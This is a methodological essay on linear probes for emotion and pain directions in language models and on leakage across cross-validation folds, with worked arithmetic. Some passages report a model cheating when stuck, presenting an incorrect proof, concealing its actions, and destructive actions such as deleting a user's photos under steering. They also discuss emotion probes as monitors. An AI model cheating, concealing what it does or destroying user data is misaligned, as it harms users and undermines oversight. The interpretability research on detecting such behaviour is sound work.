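Even a clean matrix doesn't show that one can change a single concept in the model without changing others. Mueller and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Most features tracked only one of the four concepts, but strengthening a single feature often changed several concepts in the model. This is a separate question for a probe meant only to read activations, but it matters a lot if someone wants to reduce a model's "desperation" without changing anything else.

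### Close neighbours

A probe might distinguish grief from joy by detecting only unpleasantness. Distinguishing grief from sadness is harder. In the constructed example, grief and sadness differ by only 1.3 standard deviations, so even a probe trained specifically to separate them would be right only about 74% of the time.

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained probes for ten emotions on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. They used 400 short descriptions per emotion from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection in which crowd workers describe situations that go with a given emotion. A ten-way probe on layer 11 reached 63.6% accuracy on held-out descriptions, compared with 10% for chance and 54.6% for a classifier that saw only word counts, with more weight on rarer words. They also trained a separate probe for each of the 45 pairs of emotions,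 where chance is 50%.

| Pair | Probe on activations | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid and terrified | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| Angry and furious | 60.9% | 57.2% |
| Devastated and sad | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| Furious and grateful | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| Lonely and furious | 98.8% | 92.7% |

The probe for "afraid" and "terrified" scored 1.1 percentage points lower than the word counts. With at most 800 descriptions per pair, each score has a standard error of nearly two points, so this gap doesn't establish that word counts are better. But the comparison provides no evidence of a difference between "afraid" and "terrified" in the activations beyond the difference in the words themselves. The ten-way probe's weights for these two emotions were also the most similar that Bollepally and colleagues list, with a cosine of 0.446.

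A low score between neighbouring emotions has at least two possible explanations. Llama may hardly distinguish the two emotions, or the crowd workers may not have distinguished them. One description of "terrified" is about a tornado that came through the area last week, and another worker could easily have put it under "afraid". Testing how accurately human readers tell the same pairs apart would help to distinguish between these explanations.

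High scores also need caution, because the probe may be detecting situations rather than emotions. Lonely and furious are both unpleasant, so the 98.8% score for telling them apart can't come from unpleasantness alone. But the lonely stories in this collection might involve a partner out of town, and the furious ones a dented car door. Word counts alone reach 92.7%, and the situations could account for much of the rest. Even a probe that scored high on grief against sadness might have learned to detect a death. The neighbour contrast removes what the two emotions have in common, but it can't show whether the remaining difference is emotional.

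### What remains after removing the shared part

Another approach is to remove the overlap with rival concepts from the probe's direction and test what remains. In the biographies, Klein removed the directions in which men and women differed within each occupation, then trained a logistic regression on the rest. In Qwen, this reduced the effect of gender edits from 22% to 7% of the gap between surgeons and nurses without reducing accuracy.

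Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, made a more ambitious attempt. They looked for a direction that represents pain, in a broad sense that includes grief and humiliation, as distinct from fear, sadness and negative feeling in general. Their main data set has 200 sentences in ten equally important categories. Five describe pain: physical, psychological, social, moral (being forced to act against one's values) and cognitive (lasting confusion or repeated failure). Each of the five control categories is meant to lack pain but share something with the pain sentences:

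- fear, meaning threat without harm
- negative emotion, mainly anger and disgust
- a negative state of the world, such as decay or taxes
- bodily sensation without pain, such as sunlight on the skin
- neutral statements, such as a train entering a station

They wrote one version of the set from a rigid template, changing only one or two key words between categories, and another in freer, more natural language. Every sentence ended with "I feel:", and they mainly used the activation at the colon. The direction was the difference between the mean activation for the pain categories and the mean for all five controls. They then cleaned the direction as Anthropic's team had done, but used the control sentences instead of neutral dialogues.

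Tagliabue and colleagues repeated this on 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. On held-out sentences, the AUC for separating pain from controls was 0.91 to 1.00 with the natural-language set (median 0.98) and 0.85 to 0.94 with the template set. Small models did about as well as large ones. Averages of static word vectors also separate the sentences quite well, though Tagliabue and colleagues reply that the averages don't reproduce the direction's other properties.

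These scores are good, but the controls were part of the training contrast, so they don't test whether the direction separates pain from concepts that weren't. Four further sets test this. In every model, the direction separated pain from intense positive experiences and from everyday neutral sentences, which counts against intensity as an explanation. A third set describes sadness without pain or injury.

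The fourth set describes situations that would normally hurt, but the person feels no pain. If the direction tracked only injury, these numb sentences should score about as high as the painful ones. On a scale standardized within each model, pain sentences averaged about +0.7 to +0.9 and numb sentences about −0.4 to +0.3, so injury alone can't explain the response to pain. It does seem to explain part of it, because in every model the numb sentences scored above the controls without injury. This gap shrank when Tagliabue and colleagues averaged over all tokens. They suggest that the model had not fully processed the negation by the last token, and they call injury a minor confound.

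### Why the overlap with fear depends on the baseline

Tagliabue and colleagues also measured the cosine between the pain direction and directions for its rivals. With the natural-language set, it was only +0.12 for fear and +0.21 for negative emotion. They had computed the pain direction by subtracting all five controls, but the fear and negative-emotion directions by subtracting only neutral sentences. When they used neutral sentences as the baseline for everything, the cosines rose to +0.58 and +0.77. (These recalculations cover 23 of the 25 models, because the activations of the other two contained invalid values.)

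Simple geometry accounts for most of this. Suppose pain, fear, negative emotion and negative states of the world each contain 3 units of unpleasantness. Suppose also that every category except neutral has 3 units of something of its own, at right angles to everything else. Relative to neutral, pain and fear have only the unpleasantness in common, so their cosine is

$$\frac{3 \times 3}{\sqrt{18}\,\sqrt{18}} = 0.50$$

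Now subtract the average of the five controls from pain. Three of them are unpleasant, so their average contains $9/5 = 1.8$ units of unpleasantness, and the pain direction keeps only 1.2 of its 3. The average also contains $3/5 = 0.6$ units of what is peculiar to fear, so the pain direction ends up at −0.6 there. The cosine with fear becomes

$$\frac{1.2 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 3}{3.45 \times 4.24} \approx 0.12$$

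Pain and fear haven't changed in this example. Subtracting the controls removed most of the unpleasantness and pushed the pain direction slightly away from fear. In the real models, the cleaning step probably removed some unpleasantness too, because control sentences vary in how unpleasant they are. This may be why the direction makes the words "fear" and "concern" less likely, along with "calm" and "relaxed".

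The pain direction's overlap with other concepts depends on the baseline. Squaring the cosine between two directions gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other. Relative to neutral text, that share is about 59% for negative emotion and 34% for fear, which shows how much pain has in common with each. After the controls are subtracted, the shares fall to about 4% and 1%. The experimenters designed this second direction to exclude those concepts, so the low overlap is not independent evidence that the model represents pain separately.

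Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that pain shares a substantial component with fear and negative emotion, as any aversive state would, but that what remains is consistent across models and distinct from general negativity. The best support comes from 420 short conversations that they didn't use to find the pain direction. On average, the pain score was +0.43 when a user mistreated the model, −0.35 in ordinary conversations and −0.60 when the user was the one suffering. Fear and negative emotion scored higher for suffering users than for mistreatment of the model. Threats to shut the model down scored +0.70 on fear and only +0.23 on pain. If the pain direction only measured general negativity, its scores should have followed the same pattern as those for fear and negative emotion.

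It is less clear whether the remainder should be called "pain". Conversations with users who had migraines, broken arms or kidney stones got the lowest pain scores of all 21 types, below small talk. Tagliabue and colleagues take this to mean that the direction responds to the model's own situation, and that physical pain is less central for a system without a body. But a direction for hostility or rejection aimed at the listener could produce a similar pattern. The result is good evidence that the direction differs from fear, but much weaker evidence that it represents pain.

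Sadness is the other weak point. The controls for negative emotion mostly avoided it, so subtracting them could remove little of it. The sadness direction had a cosine of +0.38 with the pain direction, the highest of the rivals. The two directions also had similar effects when Tagliabue and colleagues added them to the activations of a fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Given a choice between deleting a user's photos and doing nothing, the model chose deletion 75% of the time with the pain direction and 59% with sadness. The difference was clearest when the alternative was turning on a lamp, with rates of 83% and 10%. Tagliabue and colleagues call pain and sadness neighbouring but distinguishable, which seems fair, though the distinction depends heavily on comparisons like the last one.

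### Emotions or situations?

For emotion vectors, the hardest alternative to rule out may be that they track the kind of situation that evokes the emotion. Peiris presents two hypotheses. In the first, the vectors track functional emotions, internal states that influence behaviour roughly as emotions influence people. A "desperation" vector would then be active because the model is in something like a desperate state, which would push it towards extreme measures. In the second, the model represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action is reversible. The emotion vectors would then reflect only the part of this representation that correlates with emotional language, and wouldn't drive the behaviour.

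Peiris favours the second hypothesis, mainly because of results in Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview. When the model couldn't solve a task, its desperation signal rose, then fell once it found a way forward, even if that meant cheating. In one case, its hope and satisfaction signals rose as it presented an incorrect proof. In other tests, adding vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common. Adding vectors for negative emotions made them rarer, as did vectors for personality traits such as perfectionism, which aren't emotions. Peiris argues that a change of situation explains all of this more simply.

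The effect of perfectionism suggests that something broader than emotion is involved, but the incorrect proof is weak evidence, because people also feel satisfied with wrong answers they believe are right. A theory in which the model does whatever fits its situation is consistent with almost any result unless someone specifies the situations in advance.

Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. The system card reports that sparse-autoencoder features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these episodes, but it doesn't report the emotion vectors' activity. If the vectors didn't change, monitoring emotions would miss an important kind of misbehaviour. That result wouldn't decide between the hypotheses, though, because concealment might not involve an emotion, and the vectors could still track emotions accurately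 elsewhere.

A more direct test would keep the events fixed and vary only the character's reaction. For example, two people could receive the same redundancy letter, one with dread and the other with relief. Similar vector readings for both stories would favour the view that the vectors represent situations, while readings that changed with the reaction would favour emotions. The separation would still be imperfect, because the relief needs a reason, such as savings or another job offer, and that reason is part of the situation.

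## How do shared situations leak from training folds into test folds?

In the redundancy example, a probe could learn to detect mentions of the savings that explain the employee's relief. If several stories about the letter mention savings and some are in the training folds, the probe can correctly label those in the test fold without learning anything that applies outside redundancy.

### A model of one story's activation

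Suppose each activation is the sum of four parts:

$$x = y\,a + b_s + y\,c_s + n$$

Here $y$ is +1 for a grief story and −1 for a fear story, and $s$ is the situation. For example, two stories can share the situation of a missed train. In the grief story, a woman misses the last train to the hospital where her father is dying. In the fear story, a man misses the last train and realizes that the stranger following him let it go too.

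- $b_s$ is the situation's own content, which both stories contain: the platform, the departures board, the long wait.
- $a$ is the common signal, the part of the difference between grief and fear that is the same in every situation.
- $c_s$ is the situation-specific signal, here the hospital as opposed to the stranger. For eviction notices it might be a late wife's workshop as opposed to children with nowhere to sleep.
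- $n$ is noise, meaning everything peculiar to one story, such as names, weather and phrasing.

A claim about grief in general needs $a$. A good score on random folds can come from any of the four parts.

### Three routes

In a nested design, with one emotion per situation, $b_s$ alone predicts the label.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give an example with four people and ten measurements of each person's walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor predictor of the disease here, since one patient is faster than one of the healthy people. But each person walks at a different speed, so a classifier trained on nine of a person's measurements will get the tenth right. Accuracy is 100% when each person's measurements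 are in both the training and test sets, and roughly 50% when all of a person's measurements are kept out of training.

A crossed design prevents this leak because $b_s$ cancels when we subtract one class average from the other, but the situation-specific signal remains. From training stories about the missed train, the probe learns to associate hospitals with grief and strangers with fear. These associations help it classify other missed-train stories that use the same plots, but may be useless for stories about evictions.

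Near-duplicate stories are the third route, and they can cause leakage in either design. A language model that writes several stories from one prompt may return two with the same heroine, the same opening and almost the same sentences. The two stories then share some of their "noise", so a probe that has fitted one has partly fitted the other.

### A worked example

The constructed example's crossed set has 200 stories about 20 situations, with 4,096 numbers in each activation. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every component, every $c_s$ has a squared length of 400, and there is no common signal ($a = 0$). Suppose also that the $c_s$ of different situations are at right angles, so that nothing learned from one situation applies to another. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each of the five folds contains exactly one story from each of the 40 combinations. This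 makes $b_s$ cancel from the probe, so we leave it out.

1. The probe trains on 80 grief stories and 80 fear stories. Half the difference between their averages is
$$w = \frac{1}{20}\sum_s c_s + e$$
where $e$ is what remains of the noise. (Halving the difference doesn't change any label.) Each class average has a noise variance of 1/80 per component, their difference has 1/40, and half the difference has 1/160.
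2. Take a test story about situation $t$. Only one of the 20 terms in $w$ overlaps with $c_t$, so a grief story scores $400/20 = 20$ on average and a fear story −20. The cut-off is at 0.
3. The story's own noise spreads its score with a variance equal to the squared length of $w$, which is about $20 \times 400/20^2 + 4096/160 = 45.6$. Overlap between $e$ and $c_t$ adds $400/160 = 2.5$. The total is 48.1, so the standard deviation is 6.94.
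4. Accuracy is $\Phi(20/6.94) = \Phi(2.88)$, or about 99.8%.

When the same kind of probe is trained without a situation, its $w$ contains no term that overlaps with $c_t$. Grief and fear stories about that situation then both score 0 on average, so accuracy is at chance (50%).

Adding a common signal $a$ with a squared length of 20 doubles the average score of a grief story on random folds to $20 + 20 = 40$. The variance rises to 68.2, the standard deviation is 8.26, and accuracy is practically 100%. If the probe instead trains on all ten stories from each of 16 situations and is tested on unseen situations, the average score is 20, all of it from $a$. The variance is $20 + 25 + 25.6 + 2.6 = 73.2$, which gives an accuracy of $\Phi(20/8.56)$, or about 99%. On random folds of 200 stories, we would expect no mistakes with the common signal and 0.4 without it, so these folds barely distinguish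 a probe that has learned something general from one that has learned 20 separate plots.

Rerunning the random folds with new assignments would give about the same scores each time. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) explains that repeating the folds on medical records makes a score more stable, but still tests the model on patients whose other records were in the training data.

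The most generous assumption behind these numbers is the size of $c_s$, which puts the grief and fear versions of a situation 40 standard deviations apart along their own direction. The difference has to be this large because the probe has only one direction for all 20 situations, and each gets a twentieth of it. With 100 situations and still ten stories for each, accuracy without a common signal falls to about 90% on random folds.

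Near-duplicates can leak labels even without such a difference. If $a$ and $c_s$ are both zero and a test story has an exact copy in training, the copy adds $4096/160 = 25.6$ to the story's score in the right direction. The score's standard deviation is about 5, so the probe is almost never wrong. If the noise in the two stories has a correlation of only 0.5, the copy adds 12.8 and accuracy on such stories is still 99.4%.

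### How shared situations can lower a score

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each test story the label of the closest training story. If stories differ a lot between situations and not at all between emotions, the closest training story will be about the same situation. In the constructed example, each story shares its situation with nine others, four with the same label and five with the other label. The classifier is therefore right only 4/9 of the time, or 44%.

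The effect is much stronger in a set with one grief story and one fear story per situation. A test story's only companion always has the wrong label. With five random folds, the companion is in training about 80% of the time, and the classifier guesses in the remaining 20%, so accuracy is about 10%. This can happen even if the activations do contain the emotion. In the model, with all the vectors at right angles, the companion is closer on average than a story with the right emotion from another situation whenever

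$$\lVert b\rVert^2 > 2\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert c\rVert^2$$

Linear probes have a milder version of this problem. When a grief story about the missed train goes into the test fold, the training folds have more fear stories than grief stories about missed trains, so $b_s$ pushes the probe slightly away from the right answer. Putting one story from each combination in every fold avoids this. A score well below chance is therefore a reason to check for shared situations before looking for a bug. The two effects can partly cancel, so a moderate score on random folds doesn't rule out leakage.

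### Why shuffling labels story by story misses the leak

In the worked example, shuffling the labels story by story, as in Wilam's control, would give about 50% accuracy, even though the probe's 99.8% comes entirely from leakage.

Shuffling the labels story by story also removes the leak. If each of the five hospital stories gets its own random label, a hospital setting no longer predicts the label, and the probe can't learn anything about hospitals that helps in the test fold. The same is true of near-duplicates, since two copies will have different labels about half the time.

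*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) explains that shuffling medical records one by one breaks the data's link to both the disease and the patient. If a classifier scores higher on the real records than on the shuffled ones, it recognizes the disease or the patient, but the comparison can't show which. For the stories, the same comparison rules out pure chance, but either the common signal or the situation-specific signal could still explain the score.

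### Swapping labels by situation

A better control removes the common signal and keeps the leak:

1. Choose half of the situations at random, ten out of 20.
2. In those ten, relabel every grief story as fear and every fear story as grief. Leave the other ten alone.
3. Run random folds with the same probe and the same settings as before.
4. Repeat with other random halves. There are 92,378 different ways to divide 20 situations into two halves, so there is no shortage.

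After the swap, hospitals may go with the label "fear" in missed-train stories, but they do so in every such story, in both the training and test folds. A probe can learn this pairing as easily as before. The common signal now points one way in ten situations and the other way in the rest, so it cancels. In the model, the swap reverses the sign of some of the $c_s$, which changes neither their lengths nor the angles between them.

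The table shows the control applied to three versions of the worked example. Where present, the common signal has a squared length of 20 and the situation-specific signals have a squared length of 400.

| Signals in the stories | Random folds | Random folds after the swap | Unseen situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation-specific only | 99.8% | 99.8% | 50% |
| Common only | 99.8% | 50% | 99.8% |
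| Both | practically 100% | 99.8% | 99% |

A score near 100% after the swap shows that the probe didn't need a common signal to reach its original score, but a common signal could still exist. In the last row, where both signals are present, the swap adds only 0.4 mistakes in 200 stories, too few to detect. Finding out whether a common signal exists requires testing the probe on situations it hasn't seen.

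A low score after the swap is more informative, because it means that shared plots and near-duplicates weren't enough for this probe and that something common to many situations must have contributed to the original result. This reasoning applies to linear probes, because a weighted sum can't add the common signal in one situation and subtract it in another. A neural network could recognize the situation and reverse its answer where necessary, so it might score well after the swap even if the stories contained no situation-specific signal.

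### Patients before stories

This control comes from medicine. Saeb and colleagues reviewed studies that used phones and wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that almost half had split the data by record rather than by person. They also simulated the problem with a formula much like the one above, but without $c_s$, because a person in their simulation is either healthy or ill. As the differences between people grew, the error on new people rose sharply, while the error on random splits barely changed when there were few people.

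The real data had a crossed design. Thirty people each carried a phone while doing the same six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs, so knowing who someone was didn't help to predict the activity. The error on random splits was still only about 2%, compared with 7% or more when the people in the test set were left out of training entirely. A classifier could learn how a particular person climbs stairs, the equivalent of $c_s$.

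Max Little raised a serious objection in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, arguing that leaving out whole people can make the score too low. If people differ a lot, removing one of them may remove an essential part of the pattern from the training data, and the classifier then underfits. A gap between the two scores could mean that random splits are too optimistic, that splits by person are too pessimistic, or both.

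Relabelling reveals leakage without changing the split. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, randomly reassigned the diagnoses of people in Parkinson's studies, giving all of a person's records the same new label, and then split the records at random. With voice recordings from 22 people, the typical AUC was 0.95 for these meaningless diagnoses and no better for the real ones. Underfitting can't produce a score like that. They found signs of underfitting when they held out whole people, but concluded that it couldn't explain the gap by itself. The relabelled scores fell as they added people, as the model would predict.

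In their data, each person had a single diagnosis, as in a nested design. They note that the method doesn't directly apply when one person can have several labels, and suggest restricted permutations, which rearrange labels only in certain ways. One such permutation swaps the two labels within a situation.

A study of autism shows how the accuracy ceiling can limit this control. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021) recorded 1,600 reaching movements by 20 autistic and 20 typically developing children. On random splits, classifiers identified both the child's group and the individual child with 100% accuracy. When Cavallo and colleagues permuted the diagnoses child by child, accuracy on the real diagnoses was not significantly better than on the permuted ones (p = 0.17). They concluded that the classifiers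 had learned to recognize individual children rather than differences between the groups.

That may be right, since classifiers tuned on random splits also did poorly on new children. But the comparison with permuted labels could hardly have come out differently, even with a very strong group difference, because the real score was already at its maximum and couldn't rise further above the permuted scores. The groups did differ. With whole children left out and the tuning done the same way, accuracy was 75%, significantly above chance.

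### Control tasks and selectivity

Research on language models uses a similar idea, with words in place of patients. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If "dog" gets label 12, a probe can only learn this by memorizing it. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

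A linear probe trained on activations from ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network trained on the same activations scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network was much better at memorizing words.

A probe can learn the control task only because the same words occur in training and test. Hewitt and Liang point out that the maximum score on this task is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest. Shared situations play the same role in the stories. The swap control is a control task that gives each combination of situation and emotion a fixed label.

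Swapping the labels in pairs gives grief and fear different labels in every situation, so recognizing the situation isn't enough to predict the label, just as in the original crossed design. A direct copy of their method would instead toss a coin for each of the 40 combinations. Grief and fear would then get the same label in about half of the situations, and recognizing one of those situations would be enough to predict its label.

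Selectivity depends on how the control task assigns labels. In the worked example without a common signal, selectivity is about 50 points if we shuffle the labels story by story and zero if we swap them by situation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". This is a little too brief because it doesn't specify how to randomize the labels. Hewitt and Liang randomized by word rather than by example because they wanted a task with a structure that a probe could memorize.

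*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to that structure because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, and because the best solution to such a task is pure memorization. The objection is fair if the control is supposed to resemble the real task, but we want a task that rewards memorization when the goal is to detect leakage.

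*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. A prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random word labels. That result would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The score may be high because the activations themselves make words easy to tell apart. Story activations surely contain information about the situation too, so a high score after the swap doesn't necessarily mean the probe is too flexible, and a simpler probe may not lower it.

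Controls can also measure something that the folds still share after a split. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They trained probes to predict whether inserting one of these activations into a run without the reasoning would produce the right answer. They put all the activations from a question in the same fold, but the folds still shared positions in the reasoning, because every question has early and late ones, and insertion works more often with activations from early positions.

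One control gave each position a fixed random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.836 for the real labels, 0.615 for the fixed random labels and 0.552 for the shuffled ones. The probes could detect position to some extent, but predicting each position's success rate accounts for only a small part of the score on the real labels. The same controls would work for stories that share a narrator or an author's stock opening.

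### Similar topics on both sides of a split

Keeping each situation on one side of the split doesn't help much if a nearly identical situation is on the other side. Researchers who study authorship have run into this problem. They want to recognize a writer's style on any topic, so they usually train on some topics and test on others. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) argue in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* that such tests can fail because topics with different names may have a lot in common.

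Sawatphol and colleagues used fan fiction, where a story's topic is the film, game or series it is based on. In ordinary splits by topic, the training data could include *X-Men: Evolution* and the test data *X-Men: The Movie*. The average text vectors of these two topics had a cosine similarity of 0.971. To build a more varied set, they started with the topic least like the others and repeatedly added the one that overlapped least with those already chosen. In a set of 70 topics, the most similar training and test topics had a cosine similarity of 0.872.

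To see how much this mattered, they built a classifier that ignored the most frequent words and so had to rely mostly on content. Its average over four performance measures was 0.874 with randomly chosen topics and 0.852 with the more varied ones. The drop was statistically significant but small. Perhaps the remaining topics still overlapped, or writers reuse their favourite nouns in different fictional worlds.

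The worked example suggests that even one training situation similar to the test situation can raise accuracy a great deal. Suppose there is no common signal, and the test situation is a missed train. One of the 16 training situations is a missed flight, whose situation-specific signal has a cosine of 0.5 with that of the missed train because both situations include the dying father and the stranger. The average score of a grief story is then $0.5 \times 400/16 = 12.5$, with a standard deviation of 7.3. The probe labels about 96% of the missed-train stories correctly, although it was trained on no stories about a missed train. With a cosine of 0.2, it still labels about 75% correctly.

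## How is a holdout by situation run, and what claim does it test?

To test a probe on new situations, an experimenter must first decide which stories share a situation, because a probe trained on stories about missed flights can do well on one about a missed train. The experimenter then runs ordinary cross-validation, but holds out whole situations instead of single stories.

1. Record the situation of every story. For generated stories, the topic in the prompt is a good starting point.
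2. Merge situations that are nearly identical, such as the missed train and the missed flight.
3. Assign whole situations to folds. In the constructed example, each of five folds gets four situations, or 40 stories.
4. Set one fold aside. Use only the other four to compute the averages for rescaling, the directions to remove in a cleaning step, and the probe itself.
5. If the layer or the penalty is still open, choose it by a second cross-validation inside those four folds, again keeping situations whole. Then refit the probe on all 16 training situations.
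6. Score the held-out stories, and record the result for each situation separately.
7. Repeat until every fold has had its turn as the test fold.

Deciding which situations to merge takes the most judgement. Experimenters can average the text vectors of all the stories about each situation, compare these averages, and read the closest pairs. This works better than comparing the differences between the grief and fear versions of each situation, even though those differences are what leaks. A signal common to different situations also makes the differences alike, so comparing them would merge situations across which the probe ought to generalise. Experimenters should set the threshold for merging before they see any probe scores.

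Baygin and colleagues show the danger of ignoring step 4 with a constructed example of 60 records that have random labels and 10,000 meaningless features. Picking the most promising features using all 60 labels before making the folds gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while picking them inside the training folds gives 51.7%. Subtracting an overall mean does much less harm, but computing the mean inside the training folds takes almost no extra work. A cleaning step based on neutral dialogues can use the same directions in every fold, unless the dialogues are about the same situations as the stories.

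Step 5 uses an inner loop because if the layer were chosen by its score on the test folds, part of the best score among the 46 layers would be luck. Baygin and colleagues warn that if the inner folds split situations between training and validation, the inner loop may favour settings that exploit leakage, even though the outer folds are clean. An experimenter could then choose a layer that separates hospitals from strangers very well but grief from fear only weakly, and the final score would be lower than necessary.

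### Five folds or one situation at a time

The holdout can also use one fold per situation instead of five. Each probe then trains on 19 situations and labels the ten stories about the twentieth. Statisticians call this leave-one-group-out cross-validation.

The main advantage of leaving out one situation at a time is the larger training set. In the earlier model of a story's activation, with a common signal of squared length 10 and everything else unchanged, a difference-of-means probe trained on all 20 situations would label 91.6% of stories about new situations correctly. Leaving out one situation at a time gives an estimate of 91.2%, five folds give 89.6%, and two folds give only about 85%. The estimates fall because, with fewer training situations, the plot of each one makes up more of the probe's direction.

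In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, a review of such methods in ecology, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) recommend giving each group its own fold for this reason, if computing time allows. In one simulation, they predicted the body mass of 50 imaginary species and kept related species in the same fold. Using five folds overestimated the error, while using ten did not.

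Leaving out one situation at a time takes more computation than using five folds of four situations. With 46 layers to choose from and four inner folds, five outer folds require 925 fits (5 × (4 × 46 + 1)) and 20 require 3,700, which is still manageable for a linear probe. Leaving out one situation at a time is also slightly riskier if the merging missed a pair of nearly identical situations, because one is always in training when the other is in the test fold. With five folds of four, the two share a fold about 16% of the time.

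In a crossed design, every held-out situation has five grief stories and five fear stories, so each situation gets its own AUC from 25 pairs. It makes sense to report accuracy as well, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Something about evictions might push all ten eviction stories above the cut-off without changing their order, and a monitor with a fixed cut-off then couldn't tell grief from fear in those stories.

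### Test folds with only one emotion

The procedure is more awkward with a nested design. If ten of the 20 situations occur only with grief and the other ten only with fear, leaving out one situation produces a test fold with a single emotion. AUC can't be calculated for that fold, because there are no pairs of a grief story and a fear story to compare. Accuracy isn't very informative either, since a probe that labelled every story as grief would score 100% on some folds and 0% on others.

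Holding out a situation also unbalances the training set. Without one grief situation, for example, it has 90 grief stories and 100 fear stories. A probe that found no signal and favoured the more common label would label all the held-out grief stories as fear. It would also label all the held-out fear stories as grief, so it would score 0% over the whole experiment.

Putting two grief situations and two fear situations in each of five folds solves both problems. Purely random assignment may not do this, because each fold of four situations has a 9% chance of containing only one emotion. scikit-learn's StratifiedGroupKFold keeps groups whole and balances the classes as far as possible.

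### What the score now estimates

Random folds estimate how often the probe is right about a new story on one of the situations in the collection:

$$A_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{s=1}^{20} P(\text{correct on a new story about } s \mid s \text{ in training})$$

Grouped folds estimate a different quantity:

$$A_{\text{grouped}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{S}}\; P(\text{correct on a new story about } s \mid s \text{ not in training})$$

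Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the population of situations from which the 20 came. The holdout therefore tests whether the probe works on new situations of the kind sampled, rather than only on new stories about the same situations.

The words "of the kind sampled" limit the claim. Success on held-out topics from Anthropic's list of 100 would support a claim about other everyday predicaments, but not about, say, an AI agent that has run out of ways to fix a program. The population of situations is also vague, because nobody drew the topics at random from a complete list. In practice, it consists of the other topics that the list's author might have written down.

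Other groupings support other claims.

| Kept whole in one fold | New in the test fold | Claim that a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Story | A story about a known situation | The probe works on further stories about these situations |
| Paraphrase family (a story with its rewrites and near-copies) | A plot without a near-copy in training | The probe works on known situations without relying on near-copies |
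| Situation | An event or setting | The probe works in new situations of the kind sampled |
| Life domain, such as work, travel or health | A whole area of life | The probe works in areas of life that no training story covered |
| Story writer, human or model | A writer's habits | The probe works on stories by other writers of the kind sampled |

Putting all the stories from a life domain in the same fold also keeps each of its situations in one fold, but grouping stories by anything other than writer can still put one writer's stories in several folds. To support the claim that a probe works for new situations and new writers, researchers have to test it on stories in which both are new. If a single language model wrote every story, no choice of folds can test the claim about writers.

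It's easy to misjudge which new writers a split tests. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that had to distinguish how 412 people's writing changed over the years from how matched texts by language models did. With folds grouped by author, it reached 94% accuracy. That supports a claim about new human authors but not about new language models, because the same three models produced the matched texts for every author.

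One can check whether a grouping is broad enough by trying the next broader one. Roberts and colleagues did this with satellite positions from 43 elk, using a model of where the animals prefer to be. The model looked outstanding when they split the positions at random, and noticeably worse and more variable when they held out whole animals. Performance fell no further when they also put animals with overlapping ranges in the same fold, so they concluded that holding out individual animals was enough. With stories, one could compare a holdout by situation with a holdout by life domain in the same way, provided that the scores are below the ceiling.

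### Keep the stories and change the folds

Since shared situations cause the leak, the better remedy is to keep the crossed design and change only the folds. Writing a new collection in which no situation occurs twice would bring back the main weakness of the nested design, because the situation itself could again reveal the emotion. Grouped folds would only partly help with this. If the grief situations were a funeral, a hospice visit and the clearing of a dead parent's flat, a probe could learn to detect death from two of them and recognise it in the third.

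Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, combine both precautions. They wanted to flag risky questions that people ask a hospital's AI assistant, and worked with 79,658 search queries from the website of a Czech cancer centre. Their probes read the output of embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, usually for search. With oncologists, they defined three scales, graded from 0 to 2, for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity.

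A probe trained simply on graded queries could learn that liver metastases are serious and parking is not. To prevent this, Řeháček and colleagues had a language model rewrite low-risk queries as high-risk ones on the same topic. The probe's direction is the average difference within these pairs:

$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v_i - a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the vector of the original query and $v_i$ that of the riskier version. Whatever the topic contributes equally to both vectors cancels. They also sorted the queries into topic clusters with an automatic method and allowed each cluster in only one of the training, validation and evaluation sets.

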